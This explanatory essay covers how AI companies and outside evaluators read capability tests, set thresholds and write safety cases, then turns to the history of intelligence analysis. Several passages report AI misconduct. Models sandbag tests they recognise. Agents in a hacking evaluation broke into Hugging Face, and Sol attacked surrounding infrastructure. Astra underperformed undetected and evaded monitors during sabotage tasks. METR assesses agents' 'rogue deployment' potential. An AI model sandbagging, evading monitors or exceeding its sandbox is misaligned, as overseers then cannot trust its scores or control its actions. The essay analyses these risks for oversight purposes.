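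The science of evaluation is young, which is a better reason for refusing to call a model safe than for refusing to call one dangerous. Evaluators who watch a model break into a well-defended network without help know that it can, but if it fails, somebody with better tools might still get it to succeed. An evaluator could therefore refuse to certify any model as safe and still be willing to say that one shouldn't be released.

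An evaluator may have other reasons for staying silent, such as not knowing how good the safeguards are. If an evaluator who usually says nothing about release objects to one model, the objection will also attract a lot of attention. The attention might be useful, but companies would have to consider the possibility of an objection whenever they invited the evaluator in.

### Conclusions without the reasoning

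Companies have to decide whether to deploy their models, so they have to draw conclusions from their tests. In 2025, Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published scores and conclusions but mostly left out the reasoning that connected them.

Stein-Perlman gave OpenAI's biology tests as one example. OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. o3 did so well on the first of four tests that OpenAI thought the test was nearing the limit of its usefulness. On the other three, it matched or substantially beat human experts. To him, these looked like the scores of a model that already had the dangerous ability. OpenAI did not explain why it thought otherwise or what result would have changed its mind.

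Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" get people through the hardest stages of making a weapon. It mentioned open-ended probing by specialists but published only the results of six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Readers could not tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert or would be safe even if it was stronger.

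Anthropic repeatedly observed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it thought might have dangerous abilities, but this does not show that Sonnet 4 lacked them. With the earlier Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had said that models now scored too high on one biology test for the test to rule out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic did not mention this and said only that they were below the threshold.

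Stein-Perlman also thought weak elicitation made many of the scores too low. On the same set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 with Sonnet 3.7, while METR had got 0.51 with an older model, Sonnet 3.6. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow the model several attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman did not think Meta's model was dangerous, but Meta's argument for that conclusion didn't work and could have led it to clear a dangerous model.

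Anthropic had noted in its report that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but allowed that there might be a good reason and wanted Anthropic to give it. A company can usually say what kind of result would change its mind without revealing dangerous details. It could still defend withholding some information, because detailed results from a biology test might help the wrong people, and a group of specialists may sensibly weigh several kinds of evidence that no single score captures.

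All these models are now old, but critics now make the same complaint about other kinds of test. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, argues that companies overstate the reliability of alignment assessments, which are meant to show whether a model tends to act against its developers' intentions. One reason it gives for doubting these assessments is that models may recognise the tests and sandbag. Redwood notes that METR relies on similar claims about reliability, although METR is less certain of them.

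Stein-Perlman's critique suggests that publishing the scores is not enough. The companies published many of theirs, but outsiders still could not tell whether the conclusions followed. He asked companies to publish the results, explain how they interpret them, and state what would change their minds, which he thought "should be easy".

### Reporting standards and outside reviews

One way to get such explanations is to agree in advance on what a report must contain. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most existing evaluation reports left out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the model. It proposes a structured format in which evaluators state each main claim with its justification. METR already does part of this. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations since 2023 and labels each by whether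 the developer took part. Twelve were partnerships with a developer, and the other three were of Chinese models.

STREAM is a narrower reporting framework for tests of chemical and biological abilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' recent reports with it and recommended that developers be more open where they still disclose little. A standard makes omissions easier to see. A reader who knows that a biology report ought to give human scores will notice when Google DeepMind leaves them out. A standard also makes a company's interpretation easier to check, but the company can fill in every heading and still draw the wrong conclusion.

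Evaluators can also state how confident they are and record any disagreement among themselves. Suppose one evaluator thinks Sol's cheating attempts should count as successes because a real user would get the same benefit from them. Including this view beside the majority's lets the decision-maker see where the judgement could have gone the other way, which a single agreed statement might hide.

The wording of the confidence statement matters too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against the companies' defences. One reader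 may take "plausibly" to mean a one-in-ten chance, and another a better than even chance.

METR had more editorial freedom with this report than with its evaluation of Sol. It first wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

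METR openly describes the limits on this freedom. Any company could have left the project without public notice before approving the use of its information. Companies could redact what they liked, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it says that needing good relations with the companies affected such decisions. Supporters of raw results could reasonably cite this as proof that interpreters leave things out, but the companies would probably have redacted raw data at least as heavily.

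Alternatively, the company can interpret the results and an outsider can criticise its interpretation. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, covering sabotage, misaligned behaviour and the automation of AI research. The company writes the argument because it knows its model and safeguards best. The reviewer comments publicly on that argument and doesn't have to produce a complete assessment. If the two disagree, an executive or a regulator can read both. But because the reviewer starts from the company's document, they may never think of a danger the company left out.

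### Safety cases

Safety cases, the structured arguments that OpenAI wants before it continues frontier training, take this idea further. Safety-critical industries have long used them, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about applying them to frontier AI as still "nascent".

A safety case begins with a claim about a stated use, for example that a company can safely give a model to its own engineers. The writers divide this into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. They might say that the model cannot break out of its isolated environment, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that staff could shut the model down in time. A reader can see which claims depend on a single test, and what would follow if that test were wrong.

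METR's main claim about Sol is that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. METR supports this with the claim that Sol is not far ahead of other leading models, which rests on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend. A critic would ask whether Sol had also cheated on OpenAI's benchmarks, and how often past models had departed from the trend. METR's summary does not answer either question. Someone who had only the three time horizons would not have known to ask these questions, because METR's conclusion did not depend on any of the three.

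The people who write a safety case set out to show that the system is safe, so they are likely to look hardest for evidence that it is. One remedy is to have a second team attack the case. That team needs access to the model as well as the document, or it can find only the mistakes that are visible on paper. It also needs enough time, and managers who will be pleased if it finds flaws. The second team can work for the company or come from outside.

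The early guidelines OpenAI published with its 28 September proposal cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI admitted that safety cases for AI would be difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. An aircraft engineer can test a wing and expect the next one of the same design to behave the same way, but a model in the middle of reinforcement learning changes while its developers write the safety case, so last week's evidence may come from a weaker system.

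By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had already introduced, and said these requirements were slowing its releases. OpenAI had compared the method with those of the nuclear industry, and seven weeks is a short time to build such a method, so the first cases are probably simpler than the ones it described.

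## Can thresholds set before testing protect the reading of the results?

A company could try to agree on how it will respond to test results before it has any. Suppose it announces in January that if a model breaks into at least five of ten practice networks, it won't release the model until its monitoring catches 95% of simulated attacks. In June, a new model breaks into six. The company doesn't have to decide whether six is worrying, because it set the threshold in January, before it knew which model would reach it or what a delay would cost.

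Setting a threshold before testing still takes judgement, but people exercise it earlier and under less pressure. If a company announces its threshold in January, anyone who read the announcement can check in June whether the company kept to it. The rule fails if the practice networks used in testing are a poor stand-in for real ones, or if the company can change the threshold once the scores come in.

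### The alarm and the finding

No automated test directly measures whether a model has reached a capability threshold such as High in biology, so OpenAI relies on "indicative thresholds", which are warning scores it sets in advance. OpenAI wants its tests to raise few false alarms (high precision) and miss few dangerous models (high recall). Lowering an indicative threshold catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones.

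OpenAI set the indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench, a biology test, at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among twelve independent experts who took it. Scientists with doctorates wrote up 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves, and the test asks three questions on each about mistakes that could spoil the experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra's score as 48.4%, or 63.5% after adjusting for refusals. Both scores exceed the threshold, but OpenAI thinks the test may be close to saturation, the point at which strong models all score too high for it to distinguish them, and is considering retiring it.

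Thresholds for the higher, Critical level in biology are hard to set. OpenAI kept one existing test and introduced three new ones based on unpublished laboratory data. In one of the new tests, the model predicts how mutations change the activity of a human protein. The indicative threshold is 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI calls setting a threshold "difficult" for each new test, and it chose preliminary numbers after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra stayed on the safe side of all four thresholds. OpenAI says it was working on replacements for its older tests before it began testing Astra, but it doesn't say in its descriptions of the new tests when it set the thresholds. If staff had seen early scores by then, the thresholds would offer much less protection.

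One of the older tests shows why a company might want to leave room for judgement. The model had to pick, from five protein designs, those that would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. The indicative threshold was 30%, and Astra scored zero. When staff read the transcripts, they found that some interim versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a setting whose name included "single_true". A strict rule would have counted the scores anyway, but the "holistic judgment" clause lets the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) give a flawed test less weight.

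But the SAG could use the same clause to explain away an alarming score. Version 2 discourages this but does not clearly forbid it. A company could go further by allowing staff to raise a rating on judgement alone but requiring new tests before they lower one.

### Ratings made as a precaution

In several of the best-known determinations, companies have used their judgement to err on the side of caution. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards against theft of the model and its use for weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed them, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It took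 the same precaution in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

A precautionary rating puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is safe. The company can then add safeguards without a long debate over an ambiguous score. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described in January 2025 why companies would need to do this. They had implicitly relied on low scores to justify releases, and the scores were no longer low. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the benchmark's questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

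"Cannot rule out" still leaves room for interpretation, because nobody can rule out a danger completely. If evaluators think there is a 5% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, executives may disagree about whether that is a danger they cannot rule out or a reasonable basis for going ahead. A company that hasn't said in advance how much doubt is too much can be strict with a model whose safeguards are ready and lenient with one whose safeguards are not. Stein-Perlman's complaint about Claude Sonnet 4 is relevant because readers could not check why it went without the safeguards that Opus 4 got.

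AI Lab Watch similarly argues in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that version 2 "isn't much of a commitment" because it includes almost nothing about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether they work well enough, and the chief executive can overrule the group.

All three precautionary ratings were also followed by a release. These cases are good evidence that companies will add safeguards when the results are unclear, but weaker evidence that companies would hold a model back.

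### What happened with GPT-6 Astra?

The Critical rating is a harder test of OpenAI's rules, because version 2 calls for a halt in development at that level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

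In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule this out for Astra. On 1 September it said that Astra met the threshold, and it began releasing the model two days later.

The decision was not based on a single score. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine V8, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. Staff then built a version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

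OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and on the operating system it went from an ordinary account to full control. This is strong evidence, but the definition refers to "many" critical systems and flaws of "all severity levels". An executive who wanted a lower rating could have insisted on a literal reading. OpenAI instead used its judgement to give the higher rating, which was more burdensome for the company.

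It is harder to say whether OpenAI then did what its framework required.

| What version 2 said about Critical models | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached this level | It announced a rewrite on 18 August and rated Astra under the 2025 version |
| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard | From 7 August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls and let other work continue; on 28 August it restarted a large training run |
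| Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk during development | It added isolated test environments, encryption, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and alignment tests before internal use |
| Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk before release | It trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, monitored customers' use of it with tools, and limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first |

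OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release until it had strengthened and tested the protections. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

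On this account, OpenAI complied with the halt clause. It specified stricter controls, stopped the work that didn't meet them, and continued the rest. The clause allows this because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI both writes the specification and judges whether it meets "a Critical standard", which version 2 left to be defined later.

Version 2 also says that OpenAI will choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level the safeguard must reach. The September announcement gives the 91.5% but no required level, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI would have delayed the release at 80%. Refusals are only one layer of protection, and the other layers may catch many of the requests that aren't refused.

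If OpenAI had called Astra Critical on 7 August, the halt clause would have applied while staff were still building the safeguards. Because OpenAI said only that it could not rule this out, it had 25 days to work on them, and it announced the Critical rating and the adequacy of the safeguards in the same post. This may be how an early warning should work, since version 2 calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI expects to reach Critical as well as on those that have. But outsiders would have seen the same events if OpenAI had delayed the finding until it was ready to release the model. The August and September announcements use "we" throughout and do not mention the SAG, so readers can't tell from them who made the judgement or whether anyone disagreed.

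OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a finding that makes both thresholds and safeguards less dependable. When staff pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Although OpenAI notes that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol, a threshold offers no protection if a model can choose to score below it.

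### Measuring a company's own research pace

Some thresholds require the company to measure itself. Anthropic tracks how much AI speeds up its own research, because a company whose models do much of the work of building the next ones could develop dangerous abilities faster than it can prepare for them. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reported that the company's internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development".

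The figure is easier to argue about than the word "dramatic", but it still needs a lot of interpretation. Suppose Anthropic's pace has doubled, so that it now makes a year's progress in six months. But it has also hired more researchers and bought more chips, which alone might have cut the time to nine months. AI then accounts for a speed-up of only 1.5 times, which is below the threshold. The nine months can only be estimated, because Anthropic did use AI. Someone also has to decide what counts as progress and how long an acceleration must last to be "sustained". The people with the best data for these estimates work for Anthropic, whose obligations depend on the answer.

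Anthropic also makes the modest claim that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a restricted version of a popular competition in AI research. METR asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. But it did not aim to verify compliance with any particular threshold. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

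Tests of this kind might show that a model is too weak to double a company's pace, but they cannot measure the pace. Outsiders need the company's records to do that, and Anthropic has shared some. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on a nonpublic document containing an internal review and some results from the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic chose what to include, but a reviewer who has seen the document can at least ask what is missing.

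### Fixed thresholds or argued reports?

Since early 2026, Anthropic's policy has relied less on fixed thresholds and more on reports that present an argument about the level of risk. The policy still uses thresholds, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to two of them, for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. But the report's section on misaligned models works more like a safety case. It bases an overall judgement on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and then discusses where the argument could be wrong.

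The case for such reports is that thresholds become outdated. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered its original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. OpenAI has also retired two of the tests it used for its High cybersecurity rating because models had mastered them.

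A report that argues for its conclusion can take into account evidence that nobody anticipated. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain. A policy based only on whether a model had crossed a capability threshold could not have accounted for those incidents.

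The same example also supports setting thresholds before testing. Anthropic's risk estimate got worse, and it released the models anyway. That may have been right, but a reader can't tell from the word "low" what Anthropic would have done differently at "moderate". The August report qualifies its claims with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely", and an author who knows which conclusion the company wants can choose the phrase that supports it. Anyone can compare a score with a published threshold without spending the days it may take to find the weak step in a long argument.

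Supporters of argued reports can reply that companies also influence threshold results, by choosing the test and the elicitation method or by revising the threshold when a model gets close to it. Some critics of the older approach agreed with its results. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release that model under ASL-3, but he wrote that its process "is breaking down" and was not on track to reach the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

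Thresholds set before testing can work alongside a broader risk assessment. Google DeepMind (2025) keeps its critical capability levels, which trigger stricter governance and safeguards, and adds a broader assessment that ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added "tracked" levels in some areas.

A company can also decide in advance what happens when its evaluators are unsure. OpenAI already has a rule like this for its internal monitoring. According to eWeek, if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false positive, they halt the process that caused it. A similar rule for releases might limit how many days a model can remain at "cannot rule out" before the company must treat it as Critical. OpenAI would find that rule much harder to keep, because halting work on a model like Astra could delay the company's most important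 product, whereas halting one process only wastes some computing time.

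## Why did intelligence services separate analysis from policy, and who objected?

Governments have argued since the 1940s about how close intelligence analysts should be to the people who make policy. AI companies have argued for only a few years about how close evaluators should be to the people who decide on a release. An intelligence analyst estimates, for instance, whether a foreign army is about to attack, and a president or minister decides how to respond. If that leader already favours a policy, the analyst usually knows which one.

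Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, gave what became the standard American answer in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949), which argued for an independent intelligence unit. He had spent the Second World War in the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency. Jack Davis, a CIA analyst who later served under Kent, describes in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* how the State Department took over the branch in 1945 and scattered its researchers among regional bureaus, where they worked directly for the officials who made policy. Kent resigned in 1946 and wrote his book. He joined the CIA in 1950 and ran its Office of National Estimates from 1952 until 1967.

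### Kent's reasons for closeness and for distance

Kent thought knowledge was useless to a government unless somebody could act on it. *The Content of Intelligence*, a shortened version of his book that the CIA used for training, compares an analyst with a road contractor. The contractor can't usefully say how hard a road will be to build without knowing where it will start and end, how much traffic it will carry, and how heavy the vehicles will be. If the first estimate is too expensive, the contractor and customer can discuss a narrower road or a longer route, and each learns about the other's problems. Kent called what the contractor gets from the customer "guidance".

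Analysts without guidance have to guess which countries to watch, and their research may come too late or answer the wrong question. Kent worried most that analysts who don't know why anyone wants a report will lose interest in getting it right.

Some military commanders deliberately told their intelligence officers little about their own side's forces and plans, so that hope or fear about the coming battle would not affect the estimate of the enemy. Kent saw the logic but pointed out that an officer without this information could work very hard on something of no use. An AI company could take a milder form of this precaution by hiding the launch date and expected revenue from its evaluators while still telling them everything about how the model works.

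Kent's case for distance began with practical problems. Policy officials borrow the best analysts for other work and give the rest small, urgent questions, which leaves no time for long research. Analysts who work in different offices also stop checking each other's conclusions. Kent thought good administration could fix some of these problems.

Kent knew of no administrative cure for the last problem. People who have to act soon settle on a preferred course, often before they have the relevant facts, and with time and opposition the preference hardens into a "position". Kent thought an intelligence unit under their control would sometimes become an "unabashed apologist" for it. He didn't assume that the analysts would be dishonest. He had seen supposedly impartial scholars take opposite sides over Yugoslavia and Palestine on much the same evidence, and he expected worse from analysts whose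 boss had a stake in the answer.

Kent quoted the journalist Walter Lippmann, who wanted the people who investigate and the people who act to answer to different heads, draw on different funds if possible, and have no interest in each other's success. Kent himself was less strict. He thought too much distance was more dangerous than too little, but that merging the two groups was too drastic a remedy. He therefore wanted separate organisations that constantly worked to understand each other. In a company, his approach would separate the people and their reporting lines but let information pass freely between them.

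This left Kent with the problem of getting policymakers to trust analysts. When an analyst is wrong, the policymaker usually suffers for it. Kent joked that the Light Brigade's intelligence officer probably survived its charge. Policymakers may discount advice from people who don't share their risk.

### Kendall's objection

Willmoore Kendall, a political philosopher who also taught at Yale, had briefly run Latin American research at the organisation that became the CIA. He reviewed Kent's book in *World Politics* in 1949, under the title *The Function of Intelligence*. He welcomed the book as a basis for public debate about intelligence in a democracy, but thought Kent was wrong about what analysts are for.

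Kendall complained that American intelligence was obsessed with avoiding surprises, and that its leaders were ashamed of not having told the secretary of state the day and hour at which a revolution would break out in Colombia. He thought they treated the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine" that analysts merely had to read out, even though a powerful government can change what happens. He contrasted an "absolute" prediction, for example that General de Gaulle will take power in six months, with a "contingent" one, which lists the factors that will determine whether he does and how outsiders could influence them.

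An absolute report on an AI model describes how good the model is at hacking, while a contingent report covers which kinds of attack a particular safeguard would stop and what would have to change to stop the others. The contingent report gives an executive more information to act on, but it requires evaluators to study the safeguards as well as the model.

Kendall also objected to the rule that American analysts could study foreign countries but not American policy. He said their reports therefore never considered what would happen if the United States acted differently. Other governments respond to what the United States does, so an analyst who has to ignore American policy leaves out part of the explanation, however scientific the method.

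Kendall also thought Kent had chosen the wrong readers. Kent's analysts would serve professional planners in the departments, but Kendall considered it more important to inform "politically responsible laymen", which Davis reads as including the leaders of Congress. These people act on their picture of the world, and Kendall wanted intelligence to improve it.

Kendall also objected to how analysts worked. He thought Kent's idea of research came from wartime, when the main task was to collect facts about enemies. Kendall would have hired more people trained in the theory of economics, sociology and politics, given them far fewer documents to read, and left them time to think. He was also sceptical about spies, and asked whether the head of a French intelligence agency would learn more about the United States from four agents in Washington or from an airmail subscription to the *New York Times*.

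Kendall agreed with Kent that analysts needed guidance from policymakers and weren't getting it on the most important decisions. But he thought policymakers would provide it only if analysts offered more than Kent was willing to. Kendall had the stronger case on usefulness, because officials rarely ask for a description of a problem when they could get a list of possible responses.

Kendall's case is weaker on pressure. Analysts who look for ways to achieve a leader's goal have a reason to find some, and Davis reports no answer from Kendall to Kent's worry about hardened positions. Davis also doubts that the two men ever properly debated. Kent thanked Kendall in his preface for reading the manuscript, but apparently ignored Kendall's review in his later writing.

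### From Kent's last lectures to Gates

Kent's compromise worked fairly well in the 1950s. President Eisenhower held regular meetings on national security, and the briefing books reflected the CIA's estimates, so officials had a reason to tell analysts what they needed. President Kennedy worked less formally, and the analysts were often late. In the early 1960s the CIA moved from central Washington to the Virginia suburbs. Kent now put more weight on independence, and warned a colleague that analysts who went "downtown" would begin to "serve power rather than truth".

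After Kent retired, his view became more complicated. He thought that analysts were too far from policymakers when they gave warnings and too close when they judged an enemy's intentions. Davis reconstructs this view in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* from Kent's notes for lectures in the early 1970s.

A warning works only if officials hear it, believe it and act on it. Analysts dread missing a disaster, so they warn too often. Officials discount the warnings because they know this and know how much work it takes to prepare for a crisis. Kent's main remedy was for analysts and officials to talk more.

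When estimates dealt with intentions, the danger was that readers would agree too easily. An estimate might give odds of three to one, but readers gradually forgot the chance that it was wrong and treated it as certain. This was worst when officials had already reached the same conclusion. In September 1962 Kent's office judged that the Soviet Union probably would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Four of the government's leading experts on the Soviet Union later told Kent that they had believed the estimate at the time.

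*What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?* (Brown, 2020) blames the same mistake on separation, arguing that the analysts were too far from policy to see how threatening American missiles in Turkey looked to Moscow. But the four experts, who advised the president and knew American policy well, were also wrong, so moving analysts closer to policymakers does not help much when everyone shares the same assumption.

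Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986, pushed analysts back towards policy. He complained that they knew how every government worked except their own. He wanted them to explain what each assessment implied for American policy, and preferably to point out a threat or an opportunity. The experienced analysts Davis was teaching at the time regularly cited Kent to argue against Gates.

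When President George H. W. Bush nominated Gates to lead the CIA in 1991, some of his former colleagues accused him of slanting analysis. Harold Ford, a CIA veteran of more than thirty years, was among those who testified against him. Ford's *In the CIA* (1991) described the fight to keep information "unskewed". Gates won confirmation, and in March 1992 he addressed the staff about politicisation, the bending of an assessment towards a decision somebody already prefers. He began the speech, *Guarding Against Politicization* (Gates, 1992), by telling them that their work was about truth, as far as anyone could determine it.

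The CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014) notes that he distinguished real politicisation from perceived politicisation. Analysts have trouble telling the two apart because, when a manager rejects a draft, they may not know whether the manager found the argument weak or the conclusion unwelcome. An internal review recommended training in objectivity, fewer layers of review, room for dissent, and a published procedure for complaints. These remedies concern how managers treat drafts, so they would matter even if analysts never met policymakers. Similarly, an AI company could keep its executives away from its evaluators and still have a head of testing who softens the evaluators' reports.

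### Raw reports, recommendations and dissents

Intelligence services distinguish raw intelligence from finished intelligence. An agent's report, an intercepted call or a satellite photograph is raw. It becomes finished once analysts have compared it with everything else they know, judged how reliable the source is, and explained what it implies, which Ford calls the "so what".

People who collect intelligence like to share their best finds early because they want recognition. Kent said this encouraged policymakers to become "junior grade intelligence officers", though he admitted that some became good at it. Miller (2018), in *Intelligence and Policy*, warns that officials who rely on raw data will draw conclusions without the context and qualifications an analyst would have added. Stovepiping, the practice of sending unvetted reports straight to decision-makers, makes this easier.

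Finishing a report can also introduce mistakes. Kent told a story about a country building airfields in one of its colonies. Its staff told an ally that some airfields were ready, some were about to be built, and some were only planned, on land it had not yet bought. The ally's first report kept the three groups separate and named its source. A second report, by another country, dropped the source and merged the planned airfields with those about to be built. Clerks then copied the list onto cards that had no box for unfinished airfields. Finally, mapmakers saw that each planned site was a mile square, assumed the runway would follow the diagonal, and marked it as 7,000 to 8,000 feet long. The maps showed dozens of runways that nobody ever completed.

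Nobody in the story lied, but once the footnote was gone, a later reader would have needed hours to find the error. Journalists made a similar mistake when they compared GPT-6 Astra's scores without the test conditions. Kent wanted finished reports to cite their sources, but secrecy often prevented this.

Under Kent's rules, analysts could compare courses of action if asked but could not say which they preferred. Miller recalls that Colin Powell, as secretary of state, asked analysts what they knew, what they didn't know, and what they thought, and treated what he did with their answers as his own responsibility. Miller says this made it easier for analysts to be candid. METR and UK AISI follow nearly the same rule when they assess a model without recommending for or against its release.

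But analysts can favour a policy without recommending it, by writing assessments that make one option look clearly best. Kent recalled that during the war, British intelligence could always prove that Europe had a "soft underbelly" and that every other way in was like granite.

American agencies write joint assessments called National Intelligence Estimates. An agency that disagrees can record its dissent in a footnote, though readers who skip the footnotes won't see it. Two agencies did so in the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. Miller worked for one of them, the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, and says it got both praise and abuse for its dissent.

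Under Gates, the CIA also created an ombudsman for politicisation, so that analysts could complain to someone outside their chain of command. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American agencies, later added one too. Zulauf (2021), who served as that office's ombudsman, writes that objectivity depends on formal processes and sometimes on personal courage. An ombudsman can investigate and advise, but an analyst usually has to come forward first.

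### What "likely" means

Kent preferred betting odds to phrases such as "a real possibility", which two readers could take to mean quite different things. When a deputy complained that he was turning the office into the biggest bookmaker in town, Kent replied that he would rather be a bookie than a poet, according to Davis (2002) in *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis*.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for American analysis, is a compromise between the two men. Analysts may use words, but each word has a range:

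| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from analysts' confidence, which depends on how good their evidence and reasoning are. It bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

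Suppose an AI evaluator writes, "We are fairly confident that the model could plausibly break into a small company's network." To meet the standard, the evaluator might instead write, "An attacker with basic skills would very likely be able to break into a typical small company's network using this model. We have low confidence in this judgement, because we tested the model on only ten practice networks, and nobody was defending them." The executive would then know that the evaluator puts the chance at 80% to 95% and that a better test could easily change the estimate.

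The ranges are still wide. A company might reasonably release a model at 55% and hold it back at 80%, and "likely" covers both. They also don't stop readers from forgetting the odds. Kent's readers had taken his three-to-one odds as a yes, and those odds, which equal 75%, also count as "likely".

The directive also requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, such as the runway lengths that Kent's mapmakers guessed. They must also describe the quality of their sources, consider alternatives, and explain how a judgement has changed since earlier reports.

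### Britain's committee and the case for thin walls

Britain involves policy officials in intelligence assessment. Its Joint Intelligence Committee includes the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from departments such as the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. Cabinet Office staff write a draft, experts from the agencies and departments review it together, and the committee agrees on the final text.

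Analysts get guidance this way without asking for it. Departments are also less likely to ignore an assessment that their own officials have approved, which helps with Kent's problem of warnings that nobody believes. But members who have to agree on one text may bargain away a disagreement that an American agency would have put in a footnote. The arrangement also makes analysts and policymakers more likely to share a mistake, which Kent feared most in judging intentions. Having a staff separate from the departments write the first draft offers some protection.

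Percy Cradock, who chaired the committee and advised Margaret Thatcher, wanted intelligence and policy in adjoining rooms with "thin partition walls, as in cheap hotels". Miller quotes this with approval and thinks no wall would be better still. In the State Department, where he spent 25 years, the bureau's analysts work in the same building as the policymakers and attend many of their meetings, so they learn what officials need to know without waiting for a formal request.

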